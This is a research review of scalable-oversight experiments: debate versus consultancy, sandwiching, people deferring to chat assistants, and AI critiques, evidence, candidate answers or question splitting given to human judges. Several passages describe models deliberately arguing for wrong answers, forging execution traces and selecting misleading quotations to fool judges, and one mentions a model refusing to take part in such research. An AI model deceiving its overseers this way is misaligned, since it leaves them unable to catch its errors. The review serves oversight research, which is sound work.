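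Judges' confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy after a consultancy than after a debate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate it rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. The COVID-19 judges had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying "50%" would score 0.25, so their stated probabilities were only a little better than that after debates, and worse after consultancies. Judges in both formats were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

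### Non-programmers judging code

Questions about science and health test what judges know, and questions about computer code also test whether they can follow the reasoning. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots at New York University with five people who could not program, all of whom had judged debates for Khan and colleagues. They saw a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, and had to decide which one the function would produce. Language models argued for the answers, and the judges could search the web.

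| Pilot | Adviser | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder questions | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Across both pilots, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. With five judges and four questions per pilot, the sample is too small to establish which format is better. The second pilot's consultancies were also an easy test. The judges' average confidence figures imply that the consultant defended the right answer in eight of the ten sessions, so judges could have been deceived in only two.

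Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates came from the same question, about a function that looks like a standard routine for writing a number in another base. The standard routine would convert 8 to 22 in base three, but the printed code returns 222 because one line subtracts the base instead of dividing by it. A judge who learned what such functions normally do could easily settle on 22. To see the problem, they would have to know that this line matters, much as a chemist knows to look for the word "peroxide".

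Other questions needed little programming. One judge reported working through the calculation step by step and reaching one of the two answers. A careful person could close the expertise gap on that question during the session, and the adviser may have contributed little.

Judges also caught the models making absurd claims. One function counted the sentences that began with the word "I". For the input "Hello world", a consultant defended the answer 1 by claiming that the phrase met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. A model in the second pilot stated that 14 is less than 5. A judge can spot such errors without understanding Python, but a competent liar would not make them. One judge accepted a consultant's answer mainly because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. That answer was right, but a consultant can repeat a false claim just as consistently.

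The search engine was little help. Judges made about two searches per session or fewer, and several searched only for the name of a variable. Programmers choose these names freely, so searching for one doesn't reveal what the code does. The researchers found this discouraging because a dishonest debater could, in principle, invent a consistent set of false rules for Python, and a judge who knew none of the real rules would have to look them up to notice. A reader of the researchers' account suggested that judges ask both debaters what to search for.

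### Why the researchers stopped

The New York University team wanted to simulate a future where an AI system understands far more than the person supervising it and can use that advantage to deceive. In that situation, a dishonest consultant should often fool a judge who can't program. But the judges were right in 19 of 20 consultancies, so the team concluded that the pilots had not recreated the situation and did not count them as evidence against debate.

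The models were the main obstacle. On easy questions, GPT-4-Turbo defended wrong answers with vague generalities, even when the researchers prompted it to discuss specific lines and values. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions mentioned misleading anyone, and sometimes switched sides and argued for the right answer. The models refused less often on harder questions, but there even the honest advisers made many mistakes. The researchers gave each model a step-by-step record of the program's execution, which another copy of Claude falsified for the dishonest side, but this improved the arguments only slightly.

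The team considered training a model to argue for wrong answers but did not try it. More recent models may be easier to use, because Claude Opus 4.5 argued for false statements throughout Carro and colleagues' experiment. It would also make fewer mistakes about short programs, so an experiment that failed with the older models might now be feasible.

### Why the gains are smaller than with hidden texts

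Assuming a perfect judge could score 100%, debate closed 28% of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy on the science questions and 19% on COVID-19, compared with 70% for Khan and colleagues' judges.

One likely reason is that these judges could verify little. In the hidden-text experiments, software confirmed that quotations were genuine, so both sides had to build on the same story. The science debaters could assert anything, and their judges had agreed not to look anything up. The COVID-19 advisers cited sources, but a judge without medical training may not be able to tell whether a study supports the claim attached to it. Judges who cannot check a claim may go by how an adviser presents it. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, rhetorical styles designed to exploit biases moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side used them. How much debaters quote seems to matter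 too. In Michael and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 quoted much less than human debaters did. Judges rated its evidence as worse and were right somewhat less often in its debates.

Prior beliefs are another obstacle. A debate only has to inform judges about a story they have never read, but it also has to change their minds when they start with the wrong answer about a COVID-19 claim. This was harder when judges were more confident. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers initially held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with high confidence. The 62% is based on only 13 answers. On the science questions, judges who started out less confident also gained about four points more, but that difference could be due to chance.

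A judge may also be unable to follow the argument. If a debater says that a variable equals 2 after the third step, a non-programmer can check this only by learning to do the calculation. Otherwise they have to go by whether each side contradicts itself or dodges questions. Similarly, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that some language models that gained nothing from judging debates on code and mathematics summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

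Kenton and colleagues found that, with model judges, debate does not consistently beat answering directly when both sides have the same information. Elasky and Nakasako tested debate on programming tasks and abstract puzzles and found that it did not meaningfully improve on consultancy.

Khan and colleagues trained and selected their judges, whereas the people in the science experiment read one debate each and had no chance to learn from their mistakes. Training and selection may therefore explain some of the difference in results, and practice might improve judgments of unfamiliar science too. Practice would be less likely to help with code, where the New York University judges had already practised on debates about stories and still did not know what to search for.

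## Chat assistants and judges who defer when unsure

Outside debate experiments, people mostly consult a single chat assistant, which gives its own answer, is usually right and takes follow-up questions. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that people using such an assistant scored higher than either unaided people or the assistant alone. A person can get the same kind of result without checking the assistant's answers, by answering the questions they know and accepting the assistant's answer to the rest.

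### Sandwiching

The 2022 experiment followed a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The model knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts question or train the model until they are satisfied with its answers, and then the experts score the results. The experts may not help before that point, because the exercise is a rehearsal for a future in which models know more than any expert.

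Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had learned from a lot of medical text, but it tended to imitate ordinary internet users instead of giving the best advice it could. In a sandwiching experiment, people without medical training would try to get good advice out of it, and doctors would grade the result. A reader of Cotra's proposal compared this to the problem of a business owner who knows no law and needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. They succeed if their contract is as good as one written by an owner who is also a lawyer. The reader thought people had faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution.

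*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who want a model to build software that they can neither fully specify nor check.

### The first demonstration

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first sandwiching experiment. They simplified Cotra's design by limiting people to chatting with the model and by replacing the experts with existing reference answers.

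A data-labelling company supplied ten people, five for each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, four-option exam questions that range from high school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories. Participants could look at the story but had only five minutes per question, too little time to read it all. Each person answered 100 questions with help from a chat assistant, then a different 100 without it. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and long since replaced.

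| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert ceiling (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the third row, a second model chose the most promising of 20 pieces of reasoning, and the assistant used it to answer. People with the assistant scored about ten points higher than this. They closed 55% of the gap between the unaided baseline and the expert ceiling on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The MMLU figure is less certain because its 90% ceiling is only a guess at how a committee of experts would score.

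On MMLU, people's average confidence rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it, and they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. The four people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those verdicts were right.

One mistake was on a question about which leadership style got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment. The judge asked the assistant whether it was the laissez-faire style, then started a fresh conversation and asked whether it was the authoritarian style. The assistant said no both times, so the judge chose the democratic style, but the reference answer was authoritarian. Fresh conversations are meant to expose an assistant that makes things up, because it may contradict itself. The assistant did so here, calling democratic groups the most productive in its first reply and ranking a "participative"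 style above them in its second. Noticing this would have given the judge a reason to distrust the assistant, but would not have revealed the right answer.

The published scores exclude one person from each task, one who scored 84% on MMLU without help and one who scored 89% on QuALITY without help. They knew or read too much to count as non-experts, but they were also the people an assistant was least likely to help. Excluding them left four people per task.

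Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do if the answers were unknown. This may have taught participants when to trust the assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. When people saw the right answers afterwards, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to resist the assistant that was always wrong. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy improved by less than a point between the first and second halves of the session, but people could still have learned most of what they needed from the first few answers.

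### What deferring achieves

Bowman and colleagues thought that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the assistant, for example by asking about each option separately. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for MMLU: people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest.

If k is the share of questions the person knows and a is the model's accuracy on the others, this strategy gives:

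accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and the model is right on 60. The result depends on how far their knowledge overlaps:

| Overlap | Accuracy together | Model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong on everything the person knows | 90% | 30 of 40 |
| What the model gets right is independent of what the person knows | 72% | 12 of 40 |
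| The model is right on everything the person knows | 60% | 0 of 40 |

In the middle row, the model correctly answers 42 of the 70 questions the person doesn't know. With the 30 the person does know, the pair gets 72 right. The pair is 12 points more accurate than the model alone and catches 30% of its errors, although the person checks only the answers to questions they know. In the bottom row, the same person using the same strategy adds nothing. As models learn more of what people know, cases like the middle row become cases like the bottom one, and people seem to catch fewer of the errors that newer assistants make. The strategy also works only if people recognise which answers they don't know, and many are reluctant to say "I don't know".

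The formula fits the MMLU result closely. After correcting for lucky guesses among four options, a score of 57.2% means that people knew about 43% of the answers. If the model's accuracy was independent of what they knew, deferring when unsure would have given them a score of 76%, and they scored 75.4%.

The transcripts also show the pattern that deferring would produce. On MMLU, people sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a replication with a stronger model. However, people presumably ask more about harder questions, so longer conversations could go with wrong answers even if asking questions helps.

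### Questions that people could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions on subjects where few people could rely on prior knowledge. In the first, 192 people consulted an assistant about law, medicine and an invented language. They scored 71%, significantly less than the assistant's 75%.

Each person discussed four questions with the assistant, GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of them correctly beforehand. The instructions included questioning techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended. Before the conversation, people were right 55% of the time. Afterwards, those who only chatted scored 69%, and those who first read an argument for each option scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the assistant's accuracy. Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their methods proved useful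 to an AI, but this made no measurable difference.

Each participant had one question that the assistant had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, so about 63% of the assistant's errors went uncorrected. When the assistant was right, participants chose the right answer about 82% of the time. Tossing a coin would have corrected half of the errors but lost half of the right answers.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well people checked. In 20 of these conversations, the assistant switched to arguing for the right answer. Another 12 had other causes, such as an apparent slip in entering the answer or a participant who chose correctly despite learning nothing useful. In the remaining 40, or about one error in five, people caught the assistant in a contradiction or worked out the answer from its replies. A model that stays consistent while it is wrong would give them fewer chances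 to do this.

People became more confident in the assistant's original answer during the conversation, whether or not it was right. On average, the odds they gave it rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. Reading arguments for both options made people more cautious. Their odds rose by a factor of about 2.9 overall, compared with 5.0 for people who only chatted.

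### Research that strengthened wrong answers

The second experiment covered the same subjects but gave people much more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each worked on 48 questions. They stated a probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, stated the probabilities again, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving final probabilities. They could not use other AI systems. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually right, and 75% were. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up when checking its answer.

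The lists did not help. People with them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, and neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the lists did significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, whose members earned $15 for each right answer. People with the lists moved towards GPT-4's answer less than the others did when it was right, but just as much when it was wrong.

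On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

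Finding nothing wrong with an answer is often weak evidence that it is right. A wrong legal answer may describe the facts and define every term correctly but apply the wrong exception. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer and looks up one of its claims. If the claim would check out 90% of the time when the answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, a successful check should raise the judge's confidence only to 77%. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts who reviewed the lists thought only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Most of the suggested research could therefore reassure a judge without testing the part that was wrong.

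However, rising confidence in a wrong answer doesn't prove bias, because an open-minded person who found only misleading web pages would also become more confident. To distinguish bias from the effect of misleading pages, researchers would have to compare how people search with and without an AI answer in mind.

A small extra group gives a hint. Ten people researched the same questions on the web without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. If what these people could find out was independent of what GPT-4 got right, combining the two by deferring when unsure should have produced a score well above 74%:

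| Experiment | Person alone | Model alone | Predicted from deferring, if independent | Actual score together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 57% | 76% | 75% |
| QuALITY, five minutes | 49% | 59% | 72% | 77% |
| Chat with GPT-3.5 | 55% | 75% | 78% | 71% |
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 73% | 75% | 87% | 74% |

The 87% prediction is rough because it depends on ten people who were not part of the randomised experiment and whose scores ranged from 50% to 90%. But even if people alone scored only 65%, the prediction would still be about 83%. One possible reason for the shortfall is that web research and GPT-4 succeed on the same questions. Another is that people who had already read an answer stopped looking for their own, perhaps because of confirmation bias, and so contributed less of what they knew.

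### What a better test needs

A test of how well judges check answers needs questions they cannot answer from their own knowledge. The simplest way to confirm this is to have each judge answer every question alone first, as Recchia and colleagues did. Researchers could then compare answers from before and after judges use the assistant, and count how many of the model's errors they catch on questions they first got wrong or only guessed at. A judge who merely defers would catch none of these errors. Bowman and colleagues used different questions with and without the assistant, so nobody can tell which of the assisted answers people already knew.

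The test also has to score cases the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the 76 it had got wrong. The smaller gain could be due to chance. The overall gain was about ten points, which on its own would look like better judgement in general. When people saw the model's answers directly, they adopted its wrong ones more often than not.

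Judges should not see the right answers to the test questions until the experiment is over. Bowman and colleagues planned to let people practise on a different task in later work, which would give them experience with an assistant without showing them how reliable it is on the test questions. The baseline for judges' accuracy is the score they would get by accepting everything the model says. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any method of supervision had helped human judges more than reading the answer a leading model preferred. They had tested only two simple methods, and they say their results reveal little about stronger ones, such as debates over several rounds.

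### Why the 2022 result still matters

The best evidence that Bowman and colleagues' participants did some real checking comes from QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues accept that deferring is an unlikely explanation there, since people who had not read the story could seldom know an answer in advance. The number of messages was also unrelated to accuracy on that task. Participants described asking the assistant for a quotation and then searching the story for it, or for an unusual term the assistant had mentioned, such as "radium gun". This requires no knowledge of the story and immediately exposes an invented quotation. Khan and colleagues' judges relied on similar checks when they read debates.

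People with the assistant scored five points higher on QuALITY than the formula predicts for people who defer when unsure. This doesn't prove that they exposed the assistant's errors, because skilful questioning may have improved its answers instead. If questioning raised the assistant's accuracy to the 67% it reached with the best of 20 attempts, deferring would give 77%, which matches the actual score. In that case, people with no special training would still have got better answers from the model than it gives when asked directly, which was part of what Cotra hoped non-experts could learn to do.

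On MMLU, too, deferring may explain less than the close fit suggests. The 76% figure holds only if the model did equally well on the questions people knew and on those they didn't. But questions that are easy for people were probably also easier for the model. If so, deferring alone would have produced less than 76%, and something else must have made up the difference.

Deferring to people is also useful in itself when they know things the model doesn't. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared human raters with an AI system at judging whether sentences were factually accurate. The system did better when its confidence was high and the raters did better when it was low, so sending them only the low-confidence cases raised overall accuracy. This requires the system's confidence to be a reliable guide to its mistakes, but doesn't require people to notice the limits of their own knowledge.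 In other cases, the person has information that nobody has given the model. A business owner who asks for a contract knows which customers pay late and which supplier is about to close, and can correct a clause that ignores this even if they can't judge whether the rest is legally sound.

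## Showing judges critiques, evidence, verdicts or alternative answers

In a chat, the judge decides what to ask. Researchers have also tried choosing in advance what the judge sees, such as a list of possible flaws, the evidence behind an answer, the AI's verdict, several candidate answers, or a question already split into parts. Most of these experiments report judges' accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. Researchers can measure over-reliance only on the wrong answers, because it means accepting a wrong answer from the AI that the judge would have rejected alone.

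### Critiques

A critique names a possible flaw, so the judge can check for that flaw instead of having to find one. In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who read its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, also from OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise computer code, using programs in which contractors had hidden bugs. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did.

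The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, and it reported more of them when it was made to list more problems. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they seem to have filtered its list more than they added to it. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, the critic did better than individual people, but a person working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

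Those reviewers could program, so they could test a reported bug. Suppose 50 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic reports a bug in 45 of those and in 20 of the sound programs. Someone who believes every report classifies 75 programs correctly, while someone who can dismiss half of the false reports classifies 85 correctly. A non-programmer will probably believe every report, because a false report about a line of code can look much like a true one.

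### Explanations compared with their sources

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check facts better with a model's explanation or with the passages the explanation was based on. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

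The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a search program. The third saw a verdict and a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from the same paragraphs. The fourth saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The fifth saw the paragraphs, the verdict and the explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
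|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, people accepted its verdict 65% of the time and did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently didn't give the wrong ones extra scrutiny. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so people who read the explanations would have been right more often if they had accepted every verdict.

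When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, but its explanation was that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, so readers could see that the explanation supported the claim. Newer models probably make this kind of mistake less often.

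Showing explanations for both sides removed the over-reliance, but also most of the benefit people got when GPT-3.5 was right. They now had to choose between two cases, and GPT-3.5 could invent support for the false one. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins. The explanation for it repeated that he was third, citing Wikipedia, while the one against it correctly put him fifth. Without the article, readers had little basis for choosing except which side sounded better. Sometimes both explanations reached the same conclusion, which would not happen with a model that could argue either side well. People mentioned such agreement in 27% of the reasons they gave for their choices.

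Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not clearly protect people from wrong verdicts. People shown both took as long as people shown only the paragraphs, so they presumably read the paragraphs. But when the verdict was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people shown only the paragraphs. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

### Evidence without a verdict

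*Human-AI Complementarity* separated evidence from verdicts more finely. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They could hide any of these parts. Ten groups, averaging 72 people, rated sentences from chatbot replies. One group worked without the fact-checker, and the other nine each saw a different version of its output.

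The main comparison covers 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of them, so people who followed it would usually have done worse than if they had relied on their own judgement.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
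| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Only quotations with the search results raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). They improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict improved accuracy further when the AI was right, but people then accepted more than half of its wrong verdicts. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. The verdict on its own had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

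People relied on the fact-checker's wrong verdicts even though the instructions said it was still learning and could be wrong, and the screen labelled each verdict as a prediction. In a follow-up, they relied on the wrong verdicts just as much when they could double their hourly pay by being accurate.

Quotations probably worked because an AI can find the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-3.5 did this with a claim about Charles Evans Hughes, and anyone shown only the facts about his death and burial could have judged the claim correctly. Selected quotations can still mislead if the AI leaves out the one that matters, as dishonest consultants did, but this fact-checker had no reason to leave any out.

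Two other versions neither helped nor harmed judges. One showed search results without selected quotations. The other showed two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, like a debate with one speech on each side. This second version was twice as long as the next longest, and people may have stopped reading.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference when the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Those working alone were now right on 74% of the 280 sentences, up from 67%, and showing people the full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70%. With practice, people seem to have learned to find much of what the quotations had given them on their own.

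### When a visible verdict helps

Evidence alone came out ahead here partly because the AI was wrong so often. If people's accuracy in each case stays fixed, the figures for the 280 sentences show what would happen with a more reliable AI:

| AI right | Person with quotations | Person with quotations, reasoning and verdict | Accepting the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
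| 75% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

Showing the verdict becomes the better form of help when the AI is right about 74% of the time, but above 76%, accepting its verdict without a human check is more accurate still. The figures from Si and colleagues give almost the same result. Explanations lead to more accurate judgments than paragraphs when the model is right more than 70% of the time, and accepting the verdict is more accurate than using either above 73%. Showing the verdict therefore gives the most accurate result only over a range of two or three percentage points of AI accuracy.

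This calculation is rough, because people may become more trusting as an AI improves and the rates come from sentences that were hard for the AI. But someone who mainly wants to catch the AI's errors would prefer the quotations however reliable the AI is, because people who saw them rejected 64% of the wrong verdicts instead of about 45%.

### Several candidate answers

An assistant can give the judge several possible answers to choose from instead of one verdict. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a much larger experiment, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items included factual questions, messages that might be deceptive, and plans that a household robot should either carry out or refuse.

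Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, and the researchers hid the model's ranking and confidence so that people would not simply choose its top-ranked answer. A third group received the question in parts prepared by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's verdict.

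Overall accuracy was 62.5% for people working alone and 61.7% with the candidate answers, so the help appears to have made almost no difference. Splitting the items by whether Sonnet's own answer was right gives a different picture. Per 1,000 items, the correct verdicts were:

| | Sonnet right (653 items) | Sonnet wrong (347 items) | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 (76.3%) | 127 (36.7%) | 625 (62.5%) |
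| With three candidate answers | 546 (83.6%) | 71 (20.6%) | 617 (61.7%) |

When people saw the candidate answers, they got 48 more items right where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. The total number right barely changed, but people corrected 44% fewer of Sonnet's errors. Individual raters showed the same pattern, so combining three people's answers did not cause it.

Offering alternatives failed partly because people seldom chose the right answer when Sonnet's top answer was a different one. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and the list also included the right one, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer picked the right one. People could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so the written reasons must have influenced their choices.

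In one of these questions, a chatbot told a user they were "statistically less likely" to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replied that it had no such information. The reference answer was that this reply was deceptive, and all three people working alone agreed. Sonnet's reason for the opposite answer was that the chatbot had truthfully said it did not know. Two of the three people who saw the candidate answers chose Sonnet's, although the list also included the correct answer.

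### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. The groups may therefore have differed in skill or effort, and those differences, rather than the help, may have caused some of the changes. Chance differences between groups are unlikely to explain all of the drop on Sonnet's errors, though, because the drop was large and a similar one occurred with the other form of help.

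People also did not always see the answers behind Sonnet's score in the table. On two sets of questions, Sonnet used web search when the researchers scored it but not when it helped people. This probably contributed to a 26-point fall in accuracy on factual questions, one of the largest changes in the experiment. But candidate answers raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about when laws or medical guidance treat groups differently.

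Some of the reference answers are open to doubt. In about a fifth of the items, people had to judge which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred without seeing the earlier conversation. In one item, a reply ended with a question about a movie the user had watched. Sonnet called this out of place, and people who read its reasons chose the other reply. The original user, who knew whether a movie had come up, had preferred the reply that mentioned it. People who followed Sonnet may have reasoned well from what they were shown.

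The choice of tasks matters more for everyday use. The researchers kept only tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, and rejected one about hidden flaws in code because the model scored 96%. The same help would look better with a more reliable model. If Sonnet had been right on 95% of the items, and people had remained as accurate on both its right and its wrong answers, seeing the candidate answers would have raised their overall accuracy from 74% to 80%. That is still far below the 95% they would have reached by accepting every answer. They would also have corrected only 10 of Sonnet's 50 errors per 1,000 items, compared with 18 without the candidate answers.

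### An earlier test with two candidates

Two candidate answers looked more successful in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where they raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the 122 questions about which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was unsure. People started from very different levels on the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong:

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
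|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| With two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

About two thirds of the ten-point gain came from questions the model answered correctly. People took one of its suggestions 77% of the time on those questions, and 61% of the time on the ones it got wrong.

With candidate answers, people in both experiments were correct on between a fifth and a quarter of the model's errors. People working alone had corrected only 19% of the errors in the earlier experiment, but 37% in the larger one. The suggestions therefore had little room to lower accuracy in the earlier experiment. Candidate answers seem to do the most damage when people can correct a fair share of the errors by themselves.

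The gain from seeing candidate answers also shrank, from 9.9 to 3.3 percentage points, when the researchers took a majority vote for each question. Voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% for people working alone, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% for those with candidate answers. This is plausibly because people who read the same misleading suggestion tend to make the same mistake, which a vote cannot remove, but the study had too few questions to establish this.

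"Alone" is also a loose term in that study, because people could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them entirely. Some may have seen AI answers before giving their own.

### Dividing a question into parts

Splitting a question into smaller ones might let people contribute what they know without judging the whole answer. In the version Shi and colleagues tested, Gemini split the task into parts, answered those where its confidence was high and left the others blank. The person could change Gemini's answers and had to fill in the blanks. Gemini then either split the remaining problems further or combined the parts into a final answer for the person to review.

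This raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, the best result of the three conditions. As with the candidate answers, it helped people when Gemini's own answer was right, raising their accuracy from about 78% to 89%, but hurt them when it was wrong, lowering their accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%.

In practice, people had little to fill in. On questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of the sessions. People's job became checking a series of Gemini's answers, much as if it had shown a single verdict with its reasoning. In one comparison of two chatbot replies, all but one of the parts favored the same reply, and the remaining part was a note that both replies contained the same text. With Gemini's help, all three people chose the reply it preferred, whereas all three people working alone had chosen the other.

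Dividing a question can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. One item asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's own answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct. But people saw only the parts, and in each session Gemini had filled in a different producer or birth year. The three people each chose a different wrong director. One of them had seen Refn's name as an uncertain suggestion in the first round, but a later round included an argument against it.

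The earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a worse problem with items about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link, and people had to decide whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini split this into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about the tutor's behaviour. It made similar mistakes on the other deception items, and this method got none of them right. Shi and colleagues responded by requiring the model to explain how each part related to the overall question.

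Dividing questions into parts worked best when each part was a fact that someone could look up. On 20 multi-step factual questions in the earlier study, it raised individual accuracy from 32% to 49%. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 36% to 17%. Most of those questions required people to consider several technical constraints together, and laypeople could not resolve the individual parts either.

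### Combining human and AI verdicts

If help makes people repeat the AI's errors, the people and the AI can instead answer separately, with a rule for choosing between their answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters otherwise. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and the combination was right on 89.3%. The combination's accuracy rose to 91.3% when the human raters also saw search results and quotations.

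The numbers of sentences show where the gain came from, and its limit:

| Who decided the 280 uncertain sentences | Right among those 280 | Right among the other 1,638 (AI alone) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 169 | 1,513 | 87.7% |
| People alone | 200 | 1,513 | 89.3% |
| People with quotations | 237 | 1,513 | 91.3% |

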